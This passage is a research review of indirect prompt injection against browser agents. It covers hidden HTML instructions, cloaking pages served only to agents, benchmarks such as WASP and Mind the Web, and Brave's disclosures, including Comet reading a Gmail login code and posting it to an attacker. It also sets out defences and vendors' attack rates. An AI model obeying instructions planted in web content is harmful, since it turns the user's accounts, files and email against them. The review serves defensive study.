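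Johnson and colleagues tried the strings from the five sites on two other small models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, but they didn't work on either. AdvAgent's texts had at least sometimes worked on a different model. An attacker who uses these strings therefore has to know which model the agent runs on, and also which commands its harness accepts, because each string produces one exact command. The researchers conclude that a company could protect its agent to some extent by keeping its model secret and occasionally changing its command format. Users of open-source agents don't have this protection, since anyone can look up the model and the format.

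*The Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), the later conference version, adds that common defences, such as marking page text as untrusted or masking suspicious passages, target sentences written by people and would not stop machine-generated strings. The paper did not test any defences. A filter that looks for text unlike ordinary language might detect such a string more easily than a plausible sentence.

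### Hidden instructions in page summaries

In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) returned to readable instructions and the simplest task, summarising a page. They generated mock blogs, product listings, privacy policies and other pages, and put a clean and an injected version of each online. A browser program collected the full HTML and visible text of every page. Two open models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B, received both and wrote a one-paragraph summary of each page.

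The researchers put an instruction in each injected page, in one of eight places chosen at random: a comment, a metadata tag, a script element, an encoded attribute, an ARIA label, an image description, an element with its display switched off, or fully transparent text. In their example, a metadata tag on a page of customer reviews contained an instruction to write like a pirate. The model's summary of the clean page was neutral and noted that the reviews consisted of business jargon. Its summary of the injected page opened with "Avast ye, matey!" and reported the same jargon in pirate speech. The hidden instruction changed the style of the summary, but a reader would still have learned what was on the page.

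Verma and Yadav judged by hand whether each summary had changed as intended. Llama 4 Scout followed 41 of 140 instructions (29%) and Gemma 9B followed 22 of 140 (16%). All the successful instructions were in four of the eight places.

| Hiding place | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata tag | 17 | 6 |
| Comment | 12 | 7 |
| Transparent text | 10 | 9 |
| Script element | 2 | 0 |
| The other four places | 0 | 0 |

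The overall rates don't show most of this variation. An even split would have put 17 or 18 pages in each group, so Llama 4 Scout may have followed nearly every instruction in a metadata tag and none in an ARIA label. A random draw rarely splits evenly, so the rates for single places are rough. Verma and Yadav don't explain why instructions in four places never worked. The failure of encoded instructions is unsurprising, because the model has to decode them before they can mislead it. The failure of instructions in an element with its display switched off is more puzzling, because the model received the full HTML and could read that text as easily as a comment.

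Metadata was the most effective hiding place on Llama 4 Scout and transparent text was the most effective on Gemma 9B, although the gaps for Gemma are only two or three pages. A site owner or developer using these results to decide which code to strip out would choose differently for each model.

The researchers also measured how similar the summaries of the clean and injected versions were, using two automatic scales on which identical texts score 1. Similarity in wording averaged 0.30 for Llama and 0.33 for Gemma, and similarity in meaning averaged about 0.70 for both. The meaning scores are a poor measure of the attack, because they are nearly the same for both models even though Llama followed almost twice as many instructions as Gemma. Two summaries of the same clean page would also differ somewhat, but the study didn't measure by how much.

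The page counts in the paper don't agree. The abstract gives 282 pages, half of them injected, which makes 141 injected pages. The methods section mentions 28 pages and then 141 clean and 141 injected ones, while the results table has 140 injected pages. The success rates differ too. The table gives 29.29% and 15.71%, which match 140 pages, and the discussion gives 29.08% and 15.60%, which match 141. The one-page difference doesn't affect the findings, and "28" is probably a misprint for 282, but the errors suggest that the paper had little checking.

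### Pages that only agents receive

In all these tests, every visitor received the page containing the hidden text, so anyone who looked at the source code could find it. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, argued that an attacker can avoid this risk by sending agents a different page. Serving different pages to different visitors is called cloaking, and dishonest sites have long used it to show search engines different content from what people see.

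A server can recognise many agents. Some companies publish the names and network addresses that their agents use, so that site owners can choose whether to admit them. The software that controls an agent's browser can leave traces, and an agent may move the mouse or fill in a form in ways that people don't. The server can then send the malicious page to the agent and the ordinary page to everyone else, including security scanners.

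The attacker then no longer needs to hide the instruction within the page, so comparing the code with the screen would not expose it. A suspicious user who opens the same address gets the ordinary page, with nothing unusual in its source. However, the attacker must control the server, which is hard to arrange for someone who can only post a comment on a site or contaminate one of its code libraries.

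Zychlinski tested the idea on one internal website with documentation for programmers, using the coding tool Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro in turn. When the server recognised an agent, it replaced the documentation with a page that required the visitor to prove its identity using a secret key stored on the user's computer. Zychlinski reports that the attack succeeded with all three models, but doesn't say how many times he tried it. The test shows that the attack can work from start to finish with one tool. It doesn't show whether cloaking made the agents more likely to comply, because he didn't give them the same demand on an ordinary page shown to all visitors.

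He did not test the rest of his case. He expects that sites can recognise agents reliably, that scanners will miss the malicious version, and that the attack can reach many users because an attacker only has to set up a site and wait.

Later measurements partly support the first point. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) recorded seven browsing agents and a group of people as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum on a test site. The browsers' technical details were of limited use because several agents shared them. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the agents from people and from one another, and a classifier trained on both technical and behavioural data detected all seven. Bot detection from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, caught one. A site can observe this behaviour only after it has served a page, so an attacker who relied on it would have to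 wait until a later page to switch to the malicious version. An attacker can serve the malicious page immediately to an agent that announces its name.

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues investigated whether sites do this. They requested pages from 4,705 popular sites with the same software and from the same network, changing only the name that the visitor gave. When the visitor gave the name of ChatGPT's page fetcher, 21% of sites refused the request and about 5% sent altered content. Most of the alterations were not aimed at AI. A made-up research bot also received altered content from 2.9% of sites, so for any AI name, alterations specific to AI accounted for at most 1.7 percentage points.

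Four sites sent AI visitors text that browsers didn't receive, and the text was addressed to AI systems. Two provided documentation for coding agents, and a third added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, inserted a bank's sponsored copy, which neither people nor Google's search crawler received. None of the four resembles Zychlinski's attack, although the publisher's advertisement could influence an AI system's answer without the user knowing that the text was sponsored.

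This survey could have missed a careful attacker. Chen and colleagues sent requests under the names of commercial agents but could not send them from those companies' network addresses, except for 326 pages fetched through Anthropic's product. A server that checked the address as well as the name would have recognised their requests as imitations. They also surveyed popular sites and a sample of less popular ones, but an attacker targeting agents would more likely set up a new site.

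The researchers recommend that a service which answers questions from web pages fetch each page a second time as an ordinary browser and flag any text found only in the agent's copy. The comparison needs care because pages also change by themselves. When they simply compared two copies fetched by the same browser, 7.2% of sites appeared to differ.

The two papers disagree about whether agents should identify themselves. Zychlinski advises agents to vary their technical details and blend in with human visitors, so that a hostile server can't single them out. Chen and colleagues want agents to carry proof of identity, since many honest sites refuse visitors who merely claim to be an AI company's agent. Such proof would get an agent into more sites, but it would also let a server that wants to treat agents differently identify them with certainty.

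### What an ordinary account can do

In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) objected that many attack studies give the attacker too much power. Liao and colleagues had already acknowledged that EIA has this weakness when it targets a single personal detail. The objection also applies to the login test by Johnson and colleagues, since a malicious extension that can rewrite a login page could usually read the password too. It is weaker against Zychlinski's attack, because his page asked for a secret on the user's computer that a website can't normally read.

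WASP, a public benchmark for agents, gives the attacker only an ordinary user account. The tests run on working copies of GitLab, a site where programmers share code, and of a forum modelled on Reddit. The attacker can open an issue, write a post or add a comment, but can't change the layout or anyone else's text. The user asks the agent to do a simple task, such as upvoting a post or leaving a short comment. The attacker tries to make the agent do one of 21 harmful things, such as deleting the user's project, adding the attacker as its owner or changing the email address on the account.

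Most of the planted text was visible, but half of the test cases put part of the instruction in a link's address, which is in the page code and may not appear in full on screen. These cases fall between visible and structural injection, and they show that an ordinary user can sometimes hide text on someone else's site.

Evtimov and colleagues tested each agent on 84 cases and scored each case in two ways. A language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether it had pursued the attacker's goal at any point. A separate program checked the state of the site afterwards to see whether the harmful action had taken place. The table gives the results for agents without an added warning about injection.

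| Model | Page representation | Diverted | Attacker's goal completed | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Accessibility tree | 35% | 2% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree | 32% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree and screenshot | 43% | 4% | 69% |
| o1 | Accessibility tree | 86% | 17% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Screenshot | 58% | 6% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshot | 54% | 4% | 61% |

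The Claude agents worked only from screenshots. This would have protected them from nearly all structural injection, but the attacks still diverted them more than half the time.

The attacker in these tests knew the user's request and could present the harmful step as part of it. When the attacker used a generic instruction instead, the share of cases in which the agent was diverted fell from 50% to 32% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23% to 7% for GPT-4o with screenshots. Both agents had a warning about injection in their system prompts in this comparison. Someone who posts in a busy forum usually can't know what a visiting agent has been asked to do, so the lower figures are closer to what an untargeted attack would achieve.

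Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, assumed a similar attacker and reported much higher rates. They built a travel site about European cities, left text or image comments on it, and asked agents to summarise or analyse the page. They worded the comments as notices that would help with the task, such as a claim that the page was out of date and a better version existed elsewhere.

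The researchers demonstrated the attack on four agents, and the damage depended on what each agent could access. Do Browser, an extension that works inside the user's logged-in browser, joined a video meeting with the camera and microphone on. In another test, it posted a false confession of theft on Twitter. Browser Use, which runs on the user's computer, sent a local system file to the attacker. OpenOperator runs on a remote machine without access to the user's files or accounts, but the researchers made it reload a page until it crashed.

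OpenAI's Operator was harder to misuse. It read pages as screenshots and normally asked for confirmation before submitting anything. One comment still sent it to an unrelated news site, and another made it summarise New York instead of the cities on the page. It posted a silly comment in the user's name only after the user had told it to handle the whole task while they went for coffee.

The paper's headline success rate of 80% to 100% comes from a narrower test. Shapira and colleagues ran Browser Use with different models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and made 20 attempts for each combination of model and attack. Attacks that redirected the agent or stopped its work succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts, and those that stole a file or posted on social media succeeded in 80% to 100%. When an instruction failed, they sometimes reworded it for that particular model, so the rates apply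 to an attacker who can test and reword instructions beforehand. They don't apply to Operator or the other two agents.

Several differences could explain why these attacks succeeded so much more often than WASP's. The instructions in *Mind the Web* blended in with the user's request, while those in WASP called for a plainly unrelated action. Unlike a request to upvote a post, a request to summarise a page leaves an agent free to choose its own steps. Visiting another page is easier than finding the right menu in GitLab and changing a project's ownership. The two studies also used different agents and sites, so the effect of each difference is unknown.

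These results also don't show whether hidden or visible instructions work better. Verma and Yadav's 29% and the 80% to 100% in *Mind the Web* come from different models, tasks and wordings, and none of these studies tested the same instruction on the same agent both hidden and visible. The access the attacks required is easier to compare. The visible attacks required an account on a site that accepts comments, while the structural ones required control of a page, an advertisement or a browser extension, and Zychlinski's required a whole server.

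### Diverted agents and completed attacks

The most discussed result in WASP was the gap between its two success rates, which Evtimov and colleagues called "security through incompetence". They reviewed GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that it took a first step towards the attacker's goal in nearly half of the cases they examined, but then often clicked on something irrelevant or drifted back to the user's task. In one run, the user asked the agent to comment on an issue, and a planted note sent it to the account settings to make the profile public. Once there, it stopped following the attacker's instruction and tried to return to the comment, but it had lost the issue's address and completed neither task.

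The rate of completed attacks is the product of two others:

completed attacks = share of cases diverted × share of diverted cases that the agent finishes

Attacks diverted o1 in 72 of the 84 cases, and it completed 14, or 19% of those that had diverted it. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree completed one in 27, or about 4%. These percentages assume that every completed attack also counted as a diversion. The share of diversions that end in a completed attack should rise as agents become more skilled, and the rate of completed attacks will then approach the rate of diversion unless developers reduce diversion too.

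WASP's results suggest that more skilled agents complete more attacks, but the evidence is weak. On ordinary tasks from the same sites, without any attack, o1 completed 21% and GPT-4o 19%, a small difference compared with the gap in completed attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed only 2% of the ordinary tasks but 6% of the attacks. Its harness made it operate a full desktop and log in by itself, which used up many of its steps, and the ordinary tasks were longer than those in the attack tests. Model and harness changed together across the table, so their effects can't be separated.

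A low completion rate can also reflect weak attacks. *ceLLMate* (2025), which presents a defence for browser agents, makes this criticism of the benchmark, citing its fixed attack texts, two websites and 21 goals. To test its own defence, *ceLLMate* assumes that the attacker already fully controls the agent, and runs scripts that carry out the GitLab goals directly. This tests whether the defence blocks the harmful action, regardless of how persuasive the planted text is.

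Later studies have tried to keep agents' clumsiness from distorting the results. *WebTrap* (2026) reuses WASP's goals with a simpler interface, so that an agent doesn't count as safe merely because it can't operate the site. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) tested SeeAct on whole tasks on 13 websites, with a manipulated image at one point where the agent had to choose between items. Once SeeAct had chosen the attacker's item, it usually completed the purchase or booking, and most of the remaining failures came from obstacles on the site. The attacker's task was easier than in WASP, because the agent was already going to buy something and needed no new skill to buy the wrong item.

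Newer models were still often diverted from their tasks. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* placed instructions in interface elements and found that six models were susceptible in 25% of tasks on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

*WebTrap* also counts the runs in which the agent achieves both the attacker's goal and the user's. EIA had aimed for this outcome because a user is less likely to notice such an attack.

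## 2025 and 2026: flaws found in AI browsers and the defences built against them

Most studies so far ran agents on copied pages or with test accounts. In 2025, companies began putting agents into browsers that anyone could install, including Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. A person's everyday browser is usually logged in to their email, their bank and their employer's systems, and an agent inside it can often use those accounts. A hidden instruction that would once have spoiled a summary could now make the agent act in the user's email account.

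Browsers keep sites apart with a rule called the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995 according to the University of Washington. It stops a page from one site reading or changing a page from another, even when one is embedded in the other. A person can therefore open an unsafe page in one tab while banking in the next. The rule restricts the code in the pages but not the user, who can copy an account number from one tab to another. An agent acting as the user can do the same, so a page can get around the rule if the agent follows its instructions.

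### Brave's reports on Comet and Fellou

Brave, a browser company, was building its own agent when its staff examined rival products. In August 2025, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* showed how an attacker could use a Reddit comment to take over a Comet user's Perplexity account. The comment contained an instruction hidden behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. The user opened the post and pressed Comet's button for summarising a page. Without further action from the user, the agent looked up the user's email address on Perplexity's account page, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail, and posted the address and code as a reply to the comment. The attacker could then log in as the user.

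In Brave's demonstration, the instruction was hidden in Reddit text that any reader could uncover with a click. An attacker needed only an ordinary Reddit account to post it, because the site lets users cover text. *Agentic Browser Security* mentions white text and HTML comments only as other places to hide an instruction. *Building Browser Agents* lists them as the hiding places used in the demonstration and adds access to banking portals, which the demonstration did not include.

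Comet was vulnerable because it sent part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity released a fix two days later, and Brave found it incomplete the next day. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be closed, and Brave published its report a week later. Further testing showed that Perplexity had still not fully dealt with this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again. PPC Land, however, quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying that the company had fixed the flaw and had worked with Brave to do it. That statement may refer only to the attack Brave demonstrated, which is easier to stop than every attack like it.

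In October, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, described two more flaws. One was in Comet, which let users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. The researchers placed an instruction in an image, in a colour so close to the background that a person would probably miss it. Comet extracted the words, possibly with text-recognition software, and treated them as commands. The injection was borderline visible, because someone with sharp enough eyes could have read the text on the screen.

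The other flaw was in the Fellou browser, which showed some resistance to hidden instructions but treated visible ones as trusted input. The user only had to ask Fellou to go to the attacker's page, not to summarise it. The browser then sent the page's text to its model, and that text could override what the user wanted. This is a rare case of researchers trying both hidden and visible instructions on the same product. The visible ones worked better, but Brave gives no counts, so the size of the difference is unknown.

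Brave reported the Fellou flaw on 20 August and the screenshot flaw on 1 October, and published both on 21 October. Its timeline lists no fix or reply from either company. Brave withheld the details of another flaw, in the Opera Neon browser, at the maker's request and published them later.

These reports demonstrate attacks but give no success rates, and they come from a competitor. Other researchers have found similar problems. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes working attacks that stole data and confused one login session with another. The security firm named no products because the makers had declined to coordinate the disclosure. It recommended extending the same-origin policy to agents. Kaul Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, on his own site, that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations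 when it released Atlas.

### Seven browsers in Washington

In a broader test, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington examined seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026 (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). They built test pages, opened them in each browser and asked the agent about them. They tested Atlas with and without Agent Mode, which lets it click and type by itself.

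Some of the pages contained frames, parts of a page that load from another address, as many advertisements do. The table shows the results that matter most for injection.

| Browser agent | Read hidden elements | Read frames from other sites | Typed into a page when the user asked | Typed when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Yes | No | With permission | With permission |
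| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | No | Yes | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | No | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |

Only Atlas and Claude for Chrome read hidden elements. Comet did not, six months after Brave had attacked it using Reddit's spoiler tag. Perplexity may have changed what it passes to the model, or the hidden elements in the test may have differed from Reddit's spoilers. Some of the results rest on the agents' own reports. Brave Leo, for example, replied that it saw no hidden elements in the text it had received. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that such reports are not always reliable, and that a "no" can mean either that the software withheld something or that the model declined to use it.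 The difference matters for security because an attacker may get past a model's refusal, but text that the model never receives cannot influence it.

In the test reported in the last column, the user asked the agent to do what the page instructed, which gave the agent a reason to comply that it would not have had from a real victim. Atlas in Agent Mode followed the page. Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini declined, and one of them said its security rules did not allow it to follow instructions embedded in web content. The researchers were checking only whether agents ever act on page text, and did not try to find more persuasive wording.

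They then showed how an attacker could steal data through Atlas in Agent Mode. The attacker's page contains a frame from another site, and the user asks for a summary of the page. An instruction on the page tells the agent to include the frame's contents and to enter the summary in a form, which submits itself to the attacker. The attack also worked in reverse, with a malicious frame stealing from the page around it, much as an advertisement on a webmail site might copy the user's emails. The second attack is more worrying because modern browsers and sites already limit what private information appears in a frame on another site's page.

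Neither version needs the instruction to be hidden, but the University of Washington notes that it could be hidden in a page's code. Atlas read hidden elements in both modes, so a hidden instruction could have reached its model just as a visible one could.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could also read across sites and type, but the researchers found no instruction that made them do so for an attacker. In their view, the same-origin policy in these browsers was only as strong as the model's resistance to injection. A successful injection could do the most damage in Claude for Chrome, because it was a browser extension with access to every site and could run its own scripts inside a page. It and Atlas in Agent Mode could also read passwords that appeared on the screen as dots.

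False information can do harm even when an agent obeys no malicious instruction. Several of the browsers saved chats and drew on them later. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed a fictional Alice's favourite animals, which it had read about on different sites. If one of those pages had been malicious, its contents could have entered the list too. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a fake banking site whose phone number the agent stores and later gives the user as the bank's own.

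Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, and Anthropic did not reply. OpenAI declined the report on the grounds that the researchers did not have a complete injection attack. That objection is partly fair if the attack relied on the same cooperative user as the basic test, but the researchers describe the attack as a full proof of concept, and it did move data from one site to another. Accounts differ on how Firefox and Perplexity responded. The paper lists both as not replying, the University of Washington reports that Perplexity declined, and the Roesner and Kohlbrenner project page lists Firefox both as declining and as not replying.

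The paper advises people to avoid agentic browsers for now. The browsers with the best results were also the least useful as agents. Firefox AI Mode sent its model only the text of the main page, and only when the user pressed a button, so neither the user nor an attacker could get it to book a flight.

### WebMCP: tools that a site describes to agents

Agents often struggle to find the right button on a page built for people. The Web Model Context Protocol, or WebMCP, lets a site offer them tools. A travel site might register a tool for searching flights, with a name, a description and a list of the details it needs, and an agent can call it without using the search form. Google opened a public trial in Chrome 149. As of June 2026, WebMCP was experimental, worked only in an open tab or a similar window, and was not an official web standard, according to The Drop Times' *Google Details WebMCP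 Origin Trial for Chrome 149 With DevTools Support*.

In guidance for agent developers dated 9 June 2026, Google (2026) warned of two ways to attack an agent through these tools. A malicious site can put instructions in a tool's name, description or parameters. A legitimate site can also return someone else's instructions in a tool's output, for example when the tool fetches user comments that include an attack.

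Instructions in tool descriptions are structural injections, since a visitor never sees these descriptions. They are harder to remove than text in comments or metadata. A harness can discard every HTML comment with little loss, but an agent can't use WebMCP without reading the descriptions to learn what each tool does. Instructions in a tool's output may be hidden or visible, depending on whether the same text also appears on the page.

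Someone other than the site's owner can also attack an agent, through scripts that the site loads from other companies. Chang, Yu and Yeh (2026) identified this threat and called it mid-session tool injection. EIA similarly assumed that an attacker could use contaminated libraries. With WebMCP, the attacker no longer has to disguise an instruction as part of a form, because the protocol provides a channel meant for agents.

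Google's separate guide for site builders, updated in September, describes labels that a site can attach to its tools. One label marks output that contains material from outsiders, another marks actions with serious consequences, such as a money transfer, and a third marks tools that change nothing (Google, 2026). An agent can use these to decide what to distrust and when to ask the user. The labels help an honest site whose visitors post hostile comments, but they offer little protection from a dishonest site, which can label its tools however it likes.

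The guide also recommends at most 500 characters for a tool's description and 1,500 for its output, to keep legitimate tools within the limits that agents set. A malicious instruction can easily fit into 500 characters, so the limit mostly rules out long attacks. *Intent to Experiment*, the notice in which Chrome's developers announced the trial, leaves much of the protection to the agents, which are supposed to pass on sensitive information only with the user's consent.

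These warnings are based on how the protocol works. Google gives no attack success rates for WebMCP, so it is too early to tell whether models are more likely to follow instructions in a tool's description than in ordinary page text. They might be, since a description is supposed to tell the agent how to act.

### Cleaning the page before the model reads it

A harness can remove text that visitors can't see before it passes the page to the model. This should stop most structural injections, however persuasive they are. The Washington results suggest that five of the eight setups already did something like this or used a page representation with the same effect.

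It would not have stopped the visible instructions that misled Fellou or the faint text in Brave's screenshot. It also does not limit what an agent is allowed to do once other text has misled it. Chrome with Gemini ignored hidden elements but could still read frames from other sites.

The downside depends on what the harness removes. It may remove legitimate elements that appear later, as Liao and colleagues objected, or labels that the agent needs. Experiments on page filtering from late 2026 measured some of these effects.

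Google advises a cruder kind of cleaning, in which the agent caps the amount of text it accepts and rejects the whole of any tool response over the limit. Google reasons that more untrusted text gives an attacker more room, and that a model may lose information or reason worse when its input is nearly full. The cap also blocks long but harmless documents, and short attacks still get through.

### Detectors

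A detector checks the page for attacks, usually with a separate model. Google recommends scanning the page and its tool descriptions before an agent uses any tool, and scanning each tool's output afterwards. When the detector finds an instruction, the agent should receive an error message instead of the text. Unlike a rule about hidden elements, a detector can catch visible injections.

BrowseSafe (2025) is a defence for browser agents that combines protections in the model with changes to the software around it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider it a promising direction but not a full solution, partly because an agent can mix up information from different sites without any injection. A detector that looks for instructions would not flag the fake bank's phone number, because a phone number is not an instruction.

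A more basic problem is that detectors miss some attacks. *Building Browser Agents* argues that they usually make an attack less likely to succeed without ruling out any kind of attack, and that even a very low failure rate is unacceptable when the agent can reach a user's email or bank. An attacker who can test pages against a detector can keep rewriting them until one passes.

False alarms are the main drawback of detectors for ordinary users, and they can outnumber correct warnings when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 pages contain an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages. It will flag 90 malicious pages and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its warnings will be correct. If the agent refuses every flagged page, its user will lose access to about eleven harmless pages for each attack it stops. The harmless pages might well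 include articles about prompt injection, which quote the kind of text detectors are built to flag.

### Marking page text and training models to discount it

Some defences let the model read a malicious instruction but try to stop it from obeying. Developers can do part of this without retraining the model, using a method called spotlighting. The harness marks all text that came from outside, and the developer instructs the model to treat the marked text only as information.

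Google compares two ways of marking untrusted text for WebMCP. The simpler one puts tags around the text. This adds almost no overhead, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can include it in the page, so that the text after it appears to come from outside the marked section. Google considers tags suitable only for low risks. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's work on role confusion gives another reason to doubt tags, because they found that the style of a passage influenced models more than the tags around it.

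The stronger method converts the untrusted text into Base64, a code that represents any data with 64 plain characters. Any closing tag in the page is encoded too, so it can't end the marked section. Base64 uses four characters for every three bytes of the original, so the text grows by about a third and takes up more of the model's capacity. The model must also decode the text to use it, so it still reads the attacker's sentence and has to treat it as untrusted.

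Developers try to train models to respect that boundary on their own by showing them many pages with planted instructions and rewarding them for carrying on with the user's task. To find new attacks, OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes how the company trained it through self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another.

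Trained resistance works on hidden and visible text alike, without having to tell them apart. The refusals by Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini in the Washington test probably came from such training. But a model that discounts too much of a page's text would also ignore useful instructions, as Liao and colleagues warned. Training also offers no guarantee. OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge in its account of strengthening Atlas, and Google concludes in its guidance for WebMCP that developers can't guarantee safety inside the model.

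### The makers' own attack rates

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for browsers. In November 2025, it tested its Chrome extension with an automated attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work and had up to 100 attempts. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without other protection and 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards.

By June 2026, Anthropic had a browser test with 129 environments, and VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked the company's browser agent at a much higher rate, 31% before safeguards engaged. The model tested was Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than the one in the November test. A harder test or a different way of counting is a more likely explanation than a sharp decline in the model's resistance, so the two rates can't be treated as a trend.

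For Claude Opus 5, which followed later in 2026, the reported rate fell to zero across all 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder took this figure from the model's system card, the document in which a developer publishes its safety tests. In the card, Anthropic lists resistance to injection among the model's largest gains in agent safety. The scenarios are not a random sample of possible attacks, and attackers will look for whatever the test left out. Even if they were a random sample, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

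The same model did slightly worse on a test by the security firm Gray Swan that isn't limited to browsers. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, whose system card also has a section on injection in agents, according to the table of contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

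OpenAI's August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 gives figures for agents in general. Indirect attacks succeeded on average in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the three versions of the model. TechRepublic notes that the instructions in indirect attacks can arrive in emails, web pages, files, code or the output of tools. Direct attacks written by GPT-Red, in which the user tries to override the rules, succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. The gap suggests that models are still much worse at resisting instructions in the material they work with.

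OpenAI's and Gray Swan's rates can't be compared directly, because OpenAI's is an average over attempts, while Gray Swan's is for attackers who each get 15 tries. At 3.77% per attempt, an attacker with 15 independent tries would succeed at least once about 44% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one version of an instruction will often resist the next.

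Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models by June 2026, according to the comparison in VentureBeat. It lists one test for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That test used known attacks and covered only connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services.

An attack that adapts to the model is a harder test than a fixed list of known attacks. Anthropic's November attacker could choose among techniques, and the contents page of an Anthropic system card lists browser use under robustness against adaptive attackers. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), a separate benchmark from the Washington study, also uses a model to revise each instruction after a failure. The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries the right private information from one site to another without noticing and refusing the instruction. An agent that leaks the wrong information or carries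 on with the user's task counts as having resisted.

None of the makers' figures here separates attacks in hidden markup from attacks in visible text. A low overall rate could hide a weakness to one kind, especially if the test included few examples of it. The figures also don't show whether a harness removed the hidden text or the model read it and did not follow it.

### Limits on where an agent can go

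Brave's Reddit attack needed Comet to visit Perplexity's account page and Gmail, although the user had asked only for a summary of a Reddit post. If the browser had confined the agent to Reddit, the attack would have failed even if the model had followed every hidden instruction. Such a limit is enforced outside the model, so rewording the instructions can't bypass it.

Chrome has a feature called Agent Origin Sets that, according to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, restricts Google's agent to sites related to its task. They point out that it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related and whether a malicious page could influence the decision. Anthropic blocked Claude for Chrome from some sensitive kinds of site altogether, such as banks. This protects the user's money if the agent is misled, but it also means the agent cannot help with a bank transfer.

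Keeping an agent logged out also limits what it can do. It can still compare prices, but it can't read the user's email for an attacker. In the Washington tests, Atlas in Agent Mode could see a user's personalised pages only after the user had switched it to a logged-in state. That setting persisted, so a user who switched it on for one task left it on for the next. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib recommend separating agentic browsing more clearly from ordinary browsing, so that nobody starts it by accident. They also question why a browser needs to be able to send emails when its user wants a summary of Reddit.

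Such limits hinder agents most on tasks that span several sites. Planning a holiday may involve an airline, a hotel, a map and a calendar, and the agent may not know in advance which sites it will need. Letting sites write the rules, as ceLLMate does, gives finer control, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that this puts the work on web developers and fails if the rules are wrong.

Site limits also do little against attacks that stay on one site. In WASP, the attacker wanted the agent to change settings on the GitLab site where the user had sent it to work. In EIA, the false field was in the form the user wanted to fill in.

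### Asking the user

A browser can also ask for the user's approval before the agent does something serious. A user asked to approve sending a login code to a stranger will presumably refuse. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib propose that the browser always require approval right before sending an email, whatever the agent had planned. Researchers in Washington found that requests for confirmation often stopped their simple injection attempts.

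People do not read every such question carefully, though. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research on browser warnings and permission prompts, which found that users often overlook or ignore them and that frequent prompts reduce their attention. Each question also reduces the convenience that made the agent worth using. To limit the number of questions, Google's guidance lets an agent skip them for tools that clearly change nothing, but this again relies on the site to describe its tools truthfully.

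A request for approval must also reach the user. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), planted text led browser agents to press the approval button themselves. The user had given the agent a task that only involved reading, but the text sent it to a second site, where it granted access on a consent screen, a page where users decide whether one service may use their account at another. Other tests had the agent register an address to which a service would send data automatically. Without a defence, the action went through in every attack run of the main evaluation.

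Consent screens were designed for people to click, and the site can't easily tell when an agent clicks instead. Blocking every such click would stop an agent from connecting two services even when its user wants that, so the study also included tasks that authorised the same action. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest reserving certain sensitive actions for real users, through a part of the browser's interface that an agent can't operate. The user would then have to be at the computer when the question appeared.

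## 2026: how many hidden instructions are on the public web, and who puts them there

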